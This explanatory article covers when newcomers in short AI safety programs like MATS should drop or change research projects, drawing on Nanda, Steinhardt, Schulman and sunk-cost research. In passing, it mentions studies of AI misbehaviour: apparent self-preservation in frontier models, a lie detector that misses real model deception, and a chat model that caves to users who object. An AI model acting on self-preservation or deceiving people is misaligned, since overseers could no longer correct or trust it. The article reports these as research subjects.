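# Dropping and changing research projects in short AI safety programs

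## Nanda's rules for continuing or dropping a project

Several organisations run short programs in which people new to AI safety spend a few months on research under an experienced mentor. Participants have to find a workable question, answer it and write up the answer before the program ends. Many first ideas fail, so most participants have to decide at some point whether to continue with a project or drop it for another. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published advice on this decision with explicit time limits.

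Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a model's internals to understand how the model works. The internals are its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Nanda teaches this kind of research in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentored program whose main phase is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 participants and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Nanda calls participants scholars, though MATS now calls them fellows. He has worked with about 60 of them, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page.

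### How much time there is

Nanda's group within MATS, his "stream", has its own admissions calendar. For the Winter 2026 stream, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on an executive summary. According to the call, about 32 of them would be offered a place in a five-week online phase from 29 September to 31 October 2025. The first three weeks were part-time preparation, with reading, talks and small projects lasting several days. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda based admission to the next phase largely on how that sprint went. About eight people could then join the 12-week in-person phase in Berkeley, from 5 January to 27 March 2026, where each pair wrote a paper with 1.5 hours of supervision a week.

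The next call for applications kept this structure. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes five weeks online for about 32 people, now in February and March 2026, and 12 weeks in person for about eight, from 1 June to 21 August. MATS as a whole has changed more. The announcement of the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a 10-week cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year, although the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 will again last 12 weeks.

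A two-week sprint has ten working days, so a pair that spends two of them on a dead end loses a fifth of the time on which Nanda will judge it. The in-person phase lasts 12 weeks, but a good part of that goes into writing, because Nanda tells his scholars to begin the write-up a month before a conference deadline. Each pair gets 18 hours of supervision over the whole phase, so scholars make most of their decisions about what to try next between meetings. They are even more on their own in the online phase, when Nanda has more than 30 people to look after.

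### Four stages of research

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides research into four stages, each with its own aim.

- **Ideation:** the researcher chooses a problem.
- **Exploration:** there is a problem but no firm hypothesis yet, and the aim is to gain information.
- **Understanding:** the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down, and looks for evidence that it is true or false.
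- **Distillation:** the researcher reduces the findings to a few well-supported claims and writes them up for others.

One of his examples of an exploratory starting point is the question of what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. That question might lead to the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers don't have to follow the stages in strict order. They may return to exploring after an odd result in the understanding stage or after a write-up exposes a missing experiment.

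Rules for stopping matter most during exploration, when there is no hypothesis yet for an experiment to refute. A researcher can always make another plot or look into another anomaly, and none of these can show that the work has failed. The stage is also long. In Nanda's experience, working out what is going on and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project.

Nanda thinks junior researchers tend to get stuck early because they mistakenly believe they are already in the understanding stage. They expect to have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither. He regards that state as normal, so confusion alone is a poor reason to drop a project. He wants researchers who are exploring to watch whether they are getting enough information per unit of time. In the understanding stage, he adds a second test, whether what they learn is relevant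 to the hypothesis. His limits in hours and days all come from his advice on exploration.

### The time limits

Nanda's current advice to newcomers dates from September 2025. He wrote it for anyone learning the field, including people without a mentor or a place in a program, not just his own scholars. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway mini-projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommends fuller projects in sprints of one to two weeks.

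| Kind of work | When | Condition | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | After 2 hours | Nothing learned | Switch to another approach |
| Mini-project | After two or three approaches | All were dead ends | It is fine to choose another problem |
| Fuller project | Every hour or two | None | Step back and ask whether the work is making progress |
| Fuller project | After 5 hours | Nothing new learned | Probably try a different approach |
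| Fuller project | After 2 days | Nothing new learned | Seriously consider leaving the project |
| Fuller project | End of each sprint | None | Leave the project unless it feels truly promising |

The two-hour and five-hour figures both lead to a change of approach, but they apply at different stages. Two hours is the limit for a mini-project, which may last only a day and which a newcomer does mainly for practice. Five hours is for someone who has finished several mini-projects and moved on to longer work. Nanda does not explain the difference, but the two rules are roughly consistent. Two or three failed approaches at two hours each take four to six hours, and two working days have room for about three failed approaches at five hours each. In both cases, a researcher makes roughly three serious attempts at a problem before considering another one.

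At the pace Nanda has in mind, a researcher makes a new plot every few minutes when the experiments are quick enough, so two hours can hold a couple of dozen small looks at the problem. He also asks explorers to pause before any experiment that will take more than 30 minutes and consider whether something faster would teach them as much. For people who feel stuck, he suggests quick things to try: reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, reading examples from the dataset, or setting a five-minute timer and listing ideas. Someone who has done all this for two hours and learned nothing has given the approach a reasonable trial, unlike someone who spent the time waiting for a program to finish.

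Most rows of the table depend on whether the researcher is learning, not on whether the results are good. A disappointing experiment that rules out an explanation still teaches the researcher something, so the count of hours or days starts again. Nanda also words his advice more softly for bigger decisions. He tells people to change approach after two hours without learning anything in a mini-project, but after two such days in a fuller project he tells them to "seriously consider" leaving.

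During a sprint, the researcher continues unless they have stopped learning. At the end of the sprint, they drop the project unless there is a good case for continuing, and having learned something every day is no longer enough. Nanda expects ambitious early projects to fail often, and he wants newcomers to try several before they settle on one. A project can still run for a long time under this rule, because it gets another sprint whenever it is going well.

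Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later added to the advice on exploration in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend that researchers who follow their curiosity set a fixed time limit, then check what they found against a proxy task, a concrete task that stands in for the real problem and on which they can measure progress. The limits from September help researchers notice when they have stopped learning, but with a proxy task they can also notice when they are learning a lot about something that turns out to be of no use.

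### Reviews and post-mortems

Time limits like these only work if the researcher checks them, and someone absorbed in a bug can easily forget to. Nanda therefore recommends scheduling time, ideally at least once a day, to step back and ask whether the current task is still the most important one. He advises keeping this review separate from the work itself, so that a researcher who has settled on a plan can carry it out without worrying about whether it was the best one available.

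Written goals and plans help because a researcher can check the project against them. Nanda writes down goals at three levels: the aim of the whole project (months), the part he is working towards now (weeks), and a concrete objective for the next few days. He also suggests writing a plan that estimates how long each step will take, though he expects researchers to depart from it a good deal.

At least once a week the check should be longer. His prompts for the weekly review come to roughly this:

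- What is the goal right now, and how much progress has there been towards it?
- What took up the most time?
- What got in the way?
- What mistakes happened, and what change in working method would prevent them?
- What is still confusing, and is something missing from the picture?

The answers to these questions help the researcher decide whether to drop the project, though none of the questions is directly about that decision. The first two help most. If the researcher spent the most time on something with no visible connection to the goal, they should change either the task or the goal.

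Nanda wants researchers to spend at least an hour on a post-mortem after a mini-project, reviewing what they tried, what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. After a sprint, he suggests spending an hour or two on one before deciding whether to continue or pivot. That order is sensible because someone who has already decided to continue will tend to write a post-mortem that justifies continuing. Newcomers can also use the post-mortem to record which research skills improved during the sprint, so that even a project that goes no further has produced something.

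### One project through a sprint

In this invented example, Ines and Tom are a pair in the online phase. They are curious about a small chat model that does sums correctly but gives in when the user objects to the answer. In the preparation weeks, they explore the question in a three-day mini-project. They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components, some of which a person may be able to interpret. Two hours later, they have a long list of components and no idea how any of them relate to sums. They keep the problem but change the approach, putting the tool away and reading a hundred of the model's conversations. Before lunch, they have noticed that the model gives in far more often when the user names a wrong number than when the user only expresses doubt. In their post-mortem, they write that they should have read the conversations first.

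They take the question into the two-week sprint. Their written goal is to find out whether the model's activations still contain the correct answer after it gives in. On Monday afternoon Tom notices that the model seems less likely to give in on sums containing a seven, and he spends an hour and a half investigating. When the timer goes off, he cannot explain how this would help with the goal, so he drops it.

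On Tuesday they train a probe, a simple classifier meant to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. Its accuracy varies a lot from run to run. The cause could be a bug or too little data, or the activations may not contain the answer, and after five hours they are no closer to knowing which. They switch to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them change its answer. That takes the rest of Tuesday and all of Wednesday, and they cannot make sense of the results.

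Two working days have now passed without anything new, and a third technique is no longer the obvious next step, so they have to consider leaving the project. They list what could still teach them something and find one quick test they have overlooked, in which the user mentions a wrong number in passing without objecting to anything. They give it Thursday morning and agree to move to the next problem on their list if it shows nothing. In the test, the model adopts the wrong number almost as often as it gave in to the objections, so much of what looked like giving in may be plain copying.

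At Friday's weekly review, they see that they spent two of the five days on techniques without learning anything from them, and that they could have run Thursday's test on Monday. Their written goal is also out of date, so they replace it with the hypothesis that the model repeats whichever candidate answer came last. This moves the project from exploration to understanding.

The second week goes much better. The hypothesis holds for addition and multiplication but fails for questions about capital cities, and a second model of similar size hardly copies at all. Ines and Tom learn something every day and never come near the five-hour limit. They write up the results, including the failures, and hold a two-hour post-mortem on the last afternoon.

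They then decide whether to continue. They have a result they believe and code that works, and they enjoyed the week. But the result concerns arithmetic in one small model, and neither of them can think of a next question they would choose over a new problem. The project is respectable but not truly promising, so they follow the default and drop it. If the second model had also copied, and the capital cities had given the same result as the sums, they would have had good reason to do another sprint.

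## Why stopping early can pay

Ines and Tom gave up a project that had working code and a result they believed. One reason to do so is that programs end on a fixed date, so every further week on a middling project leaves one less for a better one. Nanda warns newcomers that their first project in particular was probably a poor choice.

A beginner also loses less by dropping a project than an experienced researcher would. Nanda thinks that what beginners learn from their work matters far more than what they produce. Someone who abandons a study after a week keeps the debugging skills they gained, the code for running experiments and some sense of why the idea was weak.

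If the aim is to learn as much as possible in the time available, researchers can rank all possible work by the measure Nanda gives explorers, information per unit of time. He prefers a quick, rough experiment that gives a first hint to one that settles the question after weeks of work. The same measure works for whole projects. A researcher deciding whether to continue compares how much they would learn from another week on the current project with how much they would learn from a week on a new problem, ignoring the weeks already spent.

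### Failing fast

Nanda counts weeks or months spent on a failed direction among the largest wastes of time in research. His remedy is to "fail fast", which means supposing that the direction is doomed and asking how to find that out soonest. The researcher picks the assumption that everything else depends on and runs the quickest test that could show it to be false. During exploration, that assumption is usually whatever made the topic seem interesting. In the understanding stage, it is a prediction that follows strongly from the hypothesis.

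One hypothesis discussed earlier is that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that closes the user's turn. A full study might need thousands of conversations and several trained probes, but a pair could run a first test on a dozen conversations in an afternoon by patching in activations from another conversation at that marker. If the model relies on a summary stored there, its reply should change. If the replies stay the same, the pair have lost their main reason for doing the study, though they should check for a bug or a badly chosen layer, since either could produce the same result.

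Nanda often prefers several rough tests from different angles to one careful test. These tests don't have to involve a model's internals. In one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in frontier models, the team started with simple techniques that didn't use the internals and never needed anything more elaborate.

### What to test first

For advice on setting priorities, Nanda refers readers to *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a research lab at Berkeley. When a project has several parts that must all succeed, Steinhardt recommends doing them in order of how informative they are per unit of time, so that the ones that are quick to try and likely to fail come first. He used to begin with the easy parts, but often he then met a fundamental obstacle in the hard one and had to throw the easy work away. He doesn't think starting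 with the hardest part is quite right either, because some parts are hard only in that they take a long time.

Suppose a project needs both a tricky calculation and an untried method to work. The calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, because the researcher has done many like it. The method takes two hours and has a 65% chance. If the researcher tries the method first, there is a 35% chance that it fails and they can skip the calculation, which saves 4.2 hours on average. If they start with the calculation, there is a 10% chance that it fails and they can skip the method, which saves 12 minutes on average.

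Comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical as the number of parts grows, so Steinhardt suggests starting with the part that has the highest failure rate. He assumes that failure is equally likely to come to light at any moment while work on a part continues. A part that takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t* per hour, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the rate is about 0.22 per hour for the method and 0.009 for the calculation. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and he sorts his own guesses into rough classes.

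Researchers can also learn from part of a project before they complete that part. Someone who has to prepare a large dataset and then train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some to check whether the data are suitable. Steinhardt calls this "de-risking" and recommends doing it for every part, as far as possible, before carrying out the project.

He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason. He had had the data that showed this since the first couple of weeks. He had made little progress for over a year before he adopted his method, and afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he gives other changes some of the credit. This is one researcher's account of his own work. The rule also requires a list of parts, which someone who is still exploring often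 lacks. They can still use Nanda's question of whether they are learning, which is a rougher guide but doesn't require a list.

### Why people stay too long

People who accept all this may still find it hard to leave a project, which is one reason to set time limits in advance. The usual explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more likely to continue with something because they have already spent time or money on it that they can't get back.

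The best-known field evidence comes from Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They excluded six people who were buying as couples, then counted the ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from 54 people and the early difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

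In the same paper, Arkes and Blumer found a much larger difference with an imaginary investment. Students played the president of an airline company deciding whether to spend research money on a plane that radar cannot detect, just after a competitor had begun selling a better one. Of those told that the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 would spend the last of the money to finish it. Of those asked about starting the project, only 10 of 60 would spend the same sum. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, on average, at 41 out of 100 if the company had already invested and 34 if it had not. At the end of a sprint, an effect like this could make a project seem more promising simply because someone had worked on it for two weeks.

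Later researchers have disputed the theatre result. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) points out that a higher price can suggest a better product, so buyers who paid more may have expected better plays. The ticket seller told the discount groups that the lower price was a promotion, which weakens this objection somewhat. But the paper also lists field experiments on water purification, mosquito nets and school tutorials in which a higher price did not increase use.

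They then ran two larger experiments of their own. In the first, 1,806 people paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a counting task, and knew the possible prices beforehand. Paying $2 more made them continue for only 1.1 minutes longer, in a task that lasted about 14 minutes on average. In the second, they varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall, and more of them left before the video began. The effect is therefore slight or absent for small sums and short waits.

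Researchers mostly invest time and mental effort, and here the evidence is somewhat stronger. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, asked 821 Americans to imagine being students choosing between two competition entries, a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump. Both needed the same amount of further work, but last year's winner had also designed a rocket engine. Among those who imagined having already put time into the rocket engine, 34.5% chose to finish it, compared with 7.1% of those who had invested nothing. About two thirds of those with time invested were still willing to switch. The original study from 2001 had found no such effect for time, and in a second scenario Petrov and colleagues still found a weaker effect for time than for money. The choice between designs resembles the one a researcher faces when a half-finished idea has just lost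 its novelty.

In the experiments of *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), people solved arithmetic problems to advance small "projects" that then succeeded or failed by chance. In two samples, of 36 and 89 people, 84% and 92% were more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. Part of this may be sensible, because someone starting a project did not know whether it would need a second problem. In a cleaner comparison, people facing a hard second problem were more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. However, these investments lasted only seconds, and Bogdanov and colleagues could not fully separate effort from time.

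There is also evidence that people will keep a plainly worse option after working for it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people count letters in Latin text to earn a 10% chance of winning $10, then offered to exchange it for a 20% chance of the same prize. Of those who had worked for the 10% chance, 23% kept it, compared with 7% of people who had received it without working.

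The studies make it plausible that scholars stay with projects too long because of the work they have put in, but they do not show how often this happens, and none of these experiments followed researchers through a project. Staying is also not always a mistake. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that much apparent sunk-cost behaviour may be a reasonable way to learn. Someone who always leaves for the option that looks best may never finish anything, and so never find out what any option was worth.

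### What a mentor adds

Nanda also thinks newcomers develop conviction about research directions well before they learn to withhold it from bad ideas, so their enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that a project will work than an experienced researcher's. This complicates his rule that a project should continue only if it feels truly promising, because novices are poor judges of promise. He does not think it is a disaster if they follow a strong conviction once or twice and turn out to be wrong, especially in a mini-project, because they learn from it.

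Judgment about when to continue or pivot improves slowly. Nanda groups research skills by how long a researcher waits for feedback on them, which is minutes or hours for writing and debugging experiments, months for coming up with good ideas, and weeks for deciding whether to continue or pivot. Someone who works in two-week sprints makes only six such decisions in 12 weeks. They also rarely find out what would have become of a project they dropped, so the feedback they get is incomplete.

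A mentor can help scholars judge when to stop. Nanda says one of the most valuable things he does for his scholars is press them to pivot when a direction isn't working. He has seen many more projects than they have, and he is less invested in the current one because he hasn't just spent two weeks writing its code. But the scholars know more about their particular problem, and he thinks that can be enough for them to make a better decision than a very senior researcher, so he leaves them free not to follow a mentor's advice.

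He also suggests that scholars write down what they expect the mentor to say before each of these meetings, then ask about any difference afterwards. A scholar who predicts "continue" and hears "drop it" gets feedback on that judgment the same day, although the mentor may be wrong.

### A ten-week illustration

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much stopping early could help and how accurate a quick test has to be. A researcher has ten weeks. Each new project has a 20% chance of being good, and a good one needs six more weeks after its test.

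A researcher who commits to the first project without testing it succeeds 20% of the time. If it fails after six weeks, the remaining four weeks are too short for another project. With one-week tests, the researcher can try up to four projects and still have six weeks left. If the tests are perfect, the researcher fails only when all four projects are bad, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance of success is 59%. Perfect two-week tests leave time for only two tries, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

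A quick test can lead a researcher to drop a project that would have succeeded, which is called a false stop. If one-week tests wrongly reject half of the good projects, each try yields a usable project only 10% of the time, and the chance of finding one in four tries falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

| Test | Tries | Good projects wrongly rejected | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | 20% |
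| Two weeks | Up to 2 | None | 36% |
| One week | Up to 4 | None | 59% |
| One week | Up to 4 | A quarter | 48% |
| One week | Up to 4 | Half | 34% |

The faster test gives better results than a perfect two-week test as long as it wrongly rejects less than about 47% of good projects. It remains better than committing to the first project untested until that error rate reaches about 73%. A quick test can therefore be worth using even if it makes many mistakes.

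Steinhardt has a habit that should reduce the risk of dropping projects that could have worked. When an experiment fails, he asks why, because one attempt may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. If he only feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the idea cannot work, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic.

The calculation assumes that the projects are independent, that no bad project passes its test, and that the next project is ready immediately. Four projects that all depend on the same doubtful technique offer little more chance of success than one. If 10% of bad projects passed an otherwise perfect one-week test, and the researcher then spent six weeks on such a project, the chance of success would fall from 59% to 52%.

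The length of the program also limits how late a researcher can usefully drop a project. A test in the fifth week would leave only five weeks for a new project that needs six, too few to finish it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a more general version of this point from McAfee and colleagues, who argue that people may be right to abandon their current projects less readily when they have less time left to recover what they would invest in something new.

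## The case for staying with a project

A researcher who drops one project for another has to choose a new question, read about it and often build a new dataset before the first useful experiment. The ten-week illustration left this time out. If each change of project takes half a week on top of the one-week test, the researcher can test three projects instead of four, and the chance of success with a perfect test falls from 59% to 49%. If each change takes a full week, the researcher can test only two, and the chance falls to 36%.

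Nanda gives a similar warning, without numbers. He thinks people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly learn nothing, and people who do many things superficially end up with nothing interesting. Staying with a project also lets beginners practise getting unstuck, a skill they can't learn if they move to a new idea at every obstacle.

His time limits allow for some of this, because he first recommends changing the approach, which preserves the question and usually the data and much of the code. A researcher who leaves the project altogether loses more, but can reduce the loss by keeping a list of possible next problems and preferring ones that use the same model and tools.

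Nanda also says that different people need opposite advice. Some get lost in rabbit holes and should learn to move on. Others have analysis paralysis, waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist, and should pick something and start. He expects readers to know which mistake they tend to make and to ignore advice meant for the other. That may be optimistic, because someone who abandons a project every few days can easily believe that they are failing fast.

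### Finished work and the 12-week limit

Employers mostly see what a researcher has finished. Nanda's guide for newcomers calls a record of taking projects from start to finish the best signal of research skill. Hiring managers know little about each applicant, and every applicant wants to look good, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Published work is also some evidence of productivity and conscientiousness, which Nanda considers very hard to judge in an interview. Five abandoned projects provide little such evidence, however much the researcher learned from them. A participant who will soon apply for jobs may therefore do better to finish a middling project than to start a more exciting one.

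But a finished project doesn't have to be long. Nanda encourages newcomers to write up sprints that went well as blog posts, preprints or workshop papers. He thinks newcomers generally overestimate how good a preprint or workshop paper has to be, and he prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one. Ines and Tom could publish their two weeks of work on copied sums as a short post and still leave the project, though writing it would take several days from their next project.

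One compromise is to pivot early and then commit. Suppose a pair has 12 weeks before a conference deadline and starts writing a month before it, as Nanda advises, which leaves eight weeks for research. Two two-week sprints would leave four weeks for the main experiments, which is tight but workable. A third sprint would leave only two. In a 10-week cohort, two sprints of that length would leave only two weeks, so one-week sprints make more sense.

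The compromise works only if the default changes partway through the program from dropping projects to finishing them. A pair that still dropped projects by default in week eight would probably end the program without a paper. By then they should assume they will finish their current project, and ask what claim their evidence can support. If their hypothesis fails in week seven, they can still write up the failure or defend a narrower claim.

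Participants can also keep changing their approach after committing to a problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team, describes a MATS project in which Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did this. They wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. According to the post, they kept this goal while several methods failed and they tried several candidate datasets. The method that worked removes the parts of the model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concept. This is a simplified history of one success, so it doesn't show how many pairs have stuck to a goal just as stubbornly and failed.

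### Projects that look dead at first

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks researchers give up too early more often than too late. He first prepared *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) in 2017 for newcomers in the OpenAI Fellows program. In it, he argues that in machine learning it is hard to know whether one has tried an idea hard enough. A single wrong detail may keep a sound idea from showing any promising results, so it looks the same as an idea that could never work.

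Schulman also describes how people talk themselves into leaving a project. While they are struggling to get one idea to work, another promising idea comes along. The new one looks better partly because nobody has tried it yet, and its first results usually disappoint too. He makes an exception for ideas that are quick to try and could be very valuable.

Schulman recommends reviewing several months of work at a time. He expects to see many small dead ends, but thinks most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. If a substantial part went into projects that hadn't definitely failed but were left half-finished for newer ideas, he thinks the researcher should try harder to finish projects. Schulman can check this against a daily notebook, which he reviews every week or two. Nanda's readers could use the same kind of record to find out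 which of the two kinds of advice they need. Schulman also suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time for new ideas, perhaps one day a week, though he hadn't tried this himself.

Schulman's own career is an example. As a doctoral student, he was using a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods to try to get a simulated robot to learn to run by trial and error. Then a team at DeepMind got striking results on Atari games with a different method, Q-learning, and many researchers switched to it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it didn't suit his problem, so he kept working on policy gradients. The algorithms he developed as a result are now his best-known work.

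Nanda's team has the opposite impression of which mistake is more common, and thinks many researchers spend too long on unproductive threads. Neither side has counted how often each mistake happens, and they may have met different people. Their rules conflict less, because Schulman mainly worries about people leaving for something newer, while Nanda's limits apply to people who have stopped learning. A pair that has learned nothing for two days and has no untried idea can leave without breaking Schulman's rule. Under both rules, a pair that is still learning should stay, even if it has just read an exciting paper about something else.

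The speed of the experiments also matters. Nanda considers short feedback loops one of the big advantages of mechanistic interpretability over other machine learning research. Two days are enough to check many details when an experiment takes minutes, but may not be enough for even one fair trial when each attempt requires a long training run. Schulman's warning applies more strongly to these slower projects.

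In either case, before dropping the project, a researcher can look for the one wrong detail by testing the method on a problem with a known answer. Ines and Tom gave up on their probe after five hours without knowing whether it had a bug. They could have spent half an hour training the same probe to predict something the activations almost certainly contain, such as the first number in the sum. If that had failed too, they would have had good reason to suspect their code.

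### The pivot penalty

Large-scale evidence suggests that changing direction can hurt researchers, although it concerns much bigger changes than switching projects within a short program. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Wang, Jones and colleagues measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author cited before, and treated less overlap as a larger pivot.

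"The pivot penalty in research" analysed 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted from 1985 to 2015, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The further researchers moved from their previous work, the more trouble they had getting published and the fewer citations they received. They were also less likely to write a paper among the 5% most cited. Patents followed a similar pattern. Research on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because so many people needed it, but its impact was markedly lower when the researchers' earlier work was further from the topic.

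The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed this research under an earlier title, praises the data but says the study neglects the possible benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggests that the timing of rewards or journals' changing preferences might explain part of the result.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for changing discipline even in doctoral admissions, when applicants have little reputation or expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this penalty. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success.

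Staying with a line of work also has drawbacks when a field is changing quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years, a period that includes the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who stayed closer to their earlier work published more, but after 2012 their work had less impact. These are correlations, and the researchers were already active at leading conferences before the shift. Bao and colleagues also cite Zeng and colleagues, who found that frequent changes of topic reduce productivity early in a career and raise it later. The early-career finding is the closest of these to a newcomer's situation, but both studies concern published topics over years.

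A scholar who drops a two-week-old interpretability project for another still reads the same literature and uses most of the same tools, so the move would barely change a measure based on cited journals. The large pivot came earlier, when a physicist or software engineer decided to enter AI safety. Two weeks is also too short to build the expertise and contacts that an established scientist leaves behind when changing fields. The comparison with such a scientist is fairer if each new project is in a different part of the field and requires learning new methods.

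### How Nanda's team changed direction

Nanda's own team made a much bigger change in 2025. It gave up ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to explain almost completely how a neural network works, for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons. Newer models behave in ways that matter for safety and that researchers can now study directly. Ambitious reverse engineering, including the team's own work, had also made disappointing progress.

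Part of that disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ines and Tom tried first. The team spent much of 2024 on them. Activations rebuilt from an autoencoder's components never match the originals exactly. The researchers reduced this error for a given number of components, but they couldn't say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be before the tool became useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

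They learned more once they tested the tool on proxy tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few of these components would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The tool also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. It was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as components that respond to people or places the model knows facts about. The team decided that these results didn't justify so much of the field's effort and gave the technique a lower priority.

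A rule to stop after a set number of hours without learning anything might never have ended this work, because the scores kept improving. The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends discussing the answer with someone outside the project. Researchers who have no proxy task by then may extend the deadline once, by a fixed amount, or try another approach to the same problem. The team allows more time when experiments are slow.

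### Can a proxy task identify a slow start?

Success on a good proxy task is strong evidence that a project is viable. Failure is weaker evidence against it, partly because the result depends on the task. If Nanda's team had tested sparse autoencoders only as classifiers and as a way to remove knowledge, it would have missed what they do well. A weak method can also score well on a poorly chosen task. The team's example is a lie detector that scores well but misses real deception, because it catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie.

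Early in a project, there may be no suitable proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a MATS project led by Christina Lu and supervised by Jack Lindsey. It began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things without a clear goal for a month or two, until they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they measure whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. According to the post, the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

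They might well have stopped too soon under a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good research taste and early access to new models that few others have studied, so it can find something almost anywhere it looks. The team doesn't expect this to apply to many readers. That is a reasonable defence of the limit as a default, but Lu's project was a MATS project, so a participant whose mentor has such taste and access may have grounds for an exception.

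For most participants, a smaller test is more practical. The team counts any prediction that could turn out false as a test, such as the prediction that a minimal change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving. A project with a slow start can often produce one or two such predictions before it produces a useful tool. Failing to produce even one in two weeks of work is better evidence of a dead end than a poor score on a demanding task, though it isn't proof.

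### The objection from curiosity

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the more incremental work that Ngo was criticising.

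David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, makes a similar case to Ngo's in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using the example of Galileo. In Bau's account, Venetian senators valued the telescope because it showed them distant ships, and Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo was already deep in the debate about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. The story supports freedom in choosing a question more than it supports long patience with a failing one, since Galileo built his own telescope within days of hearing about the invention.

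Leo Gao disputes the verdict on ambitious interpretability. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks compute. If he is right, Nanda's team may have been wrong to drop a whole research direction, although it never said that others should do the same.

The team concedes to these critics that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, that strict time limits may prevent some of them, and that part of the field should explore in this way. Its members disagree about how large that part should be. But the team thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, because so many of them enjoy it. In its view, persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. It is happy for people to treat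 the two-week limit as a check-in and to continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they make that decision consciously.

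## What participants report

Few scholars from Nanda's stream have written publicly about dropping a project, and none describes using his limits in hours and days. The sprints they describe took place before Nanda published those limits in September 2025, so they could hardly have used them, though they may well have heard similar advice from him in person. Participants in other streams have written about the same decision, but they were following their own judgment or their mentors.

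### Sprints in Nanda's stream

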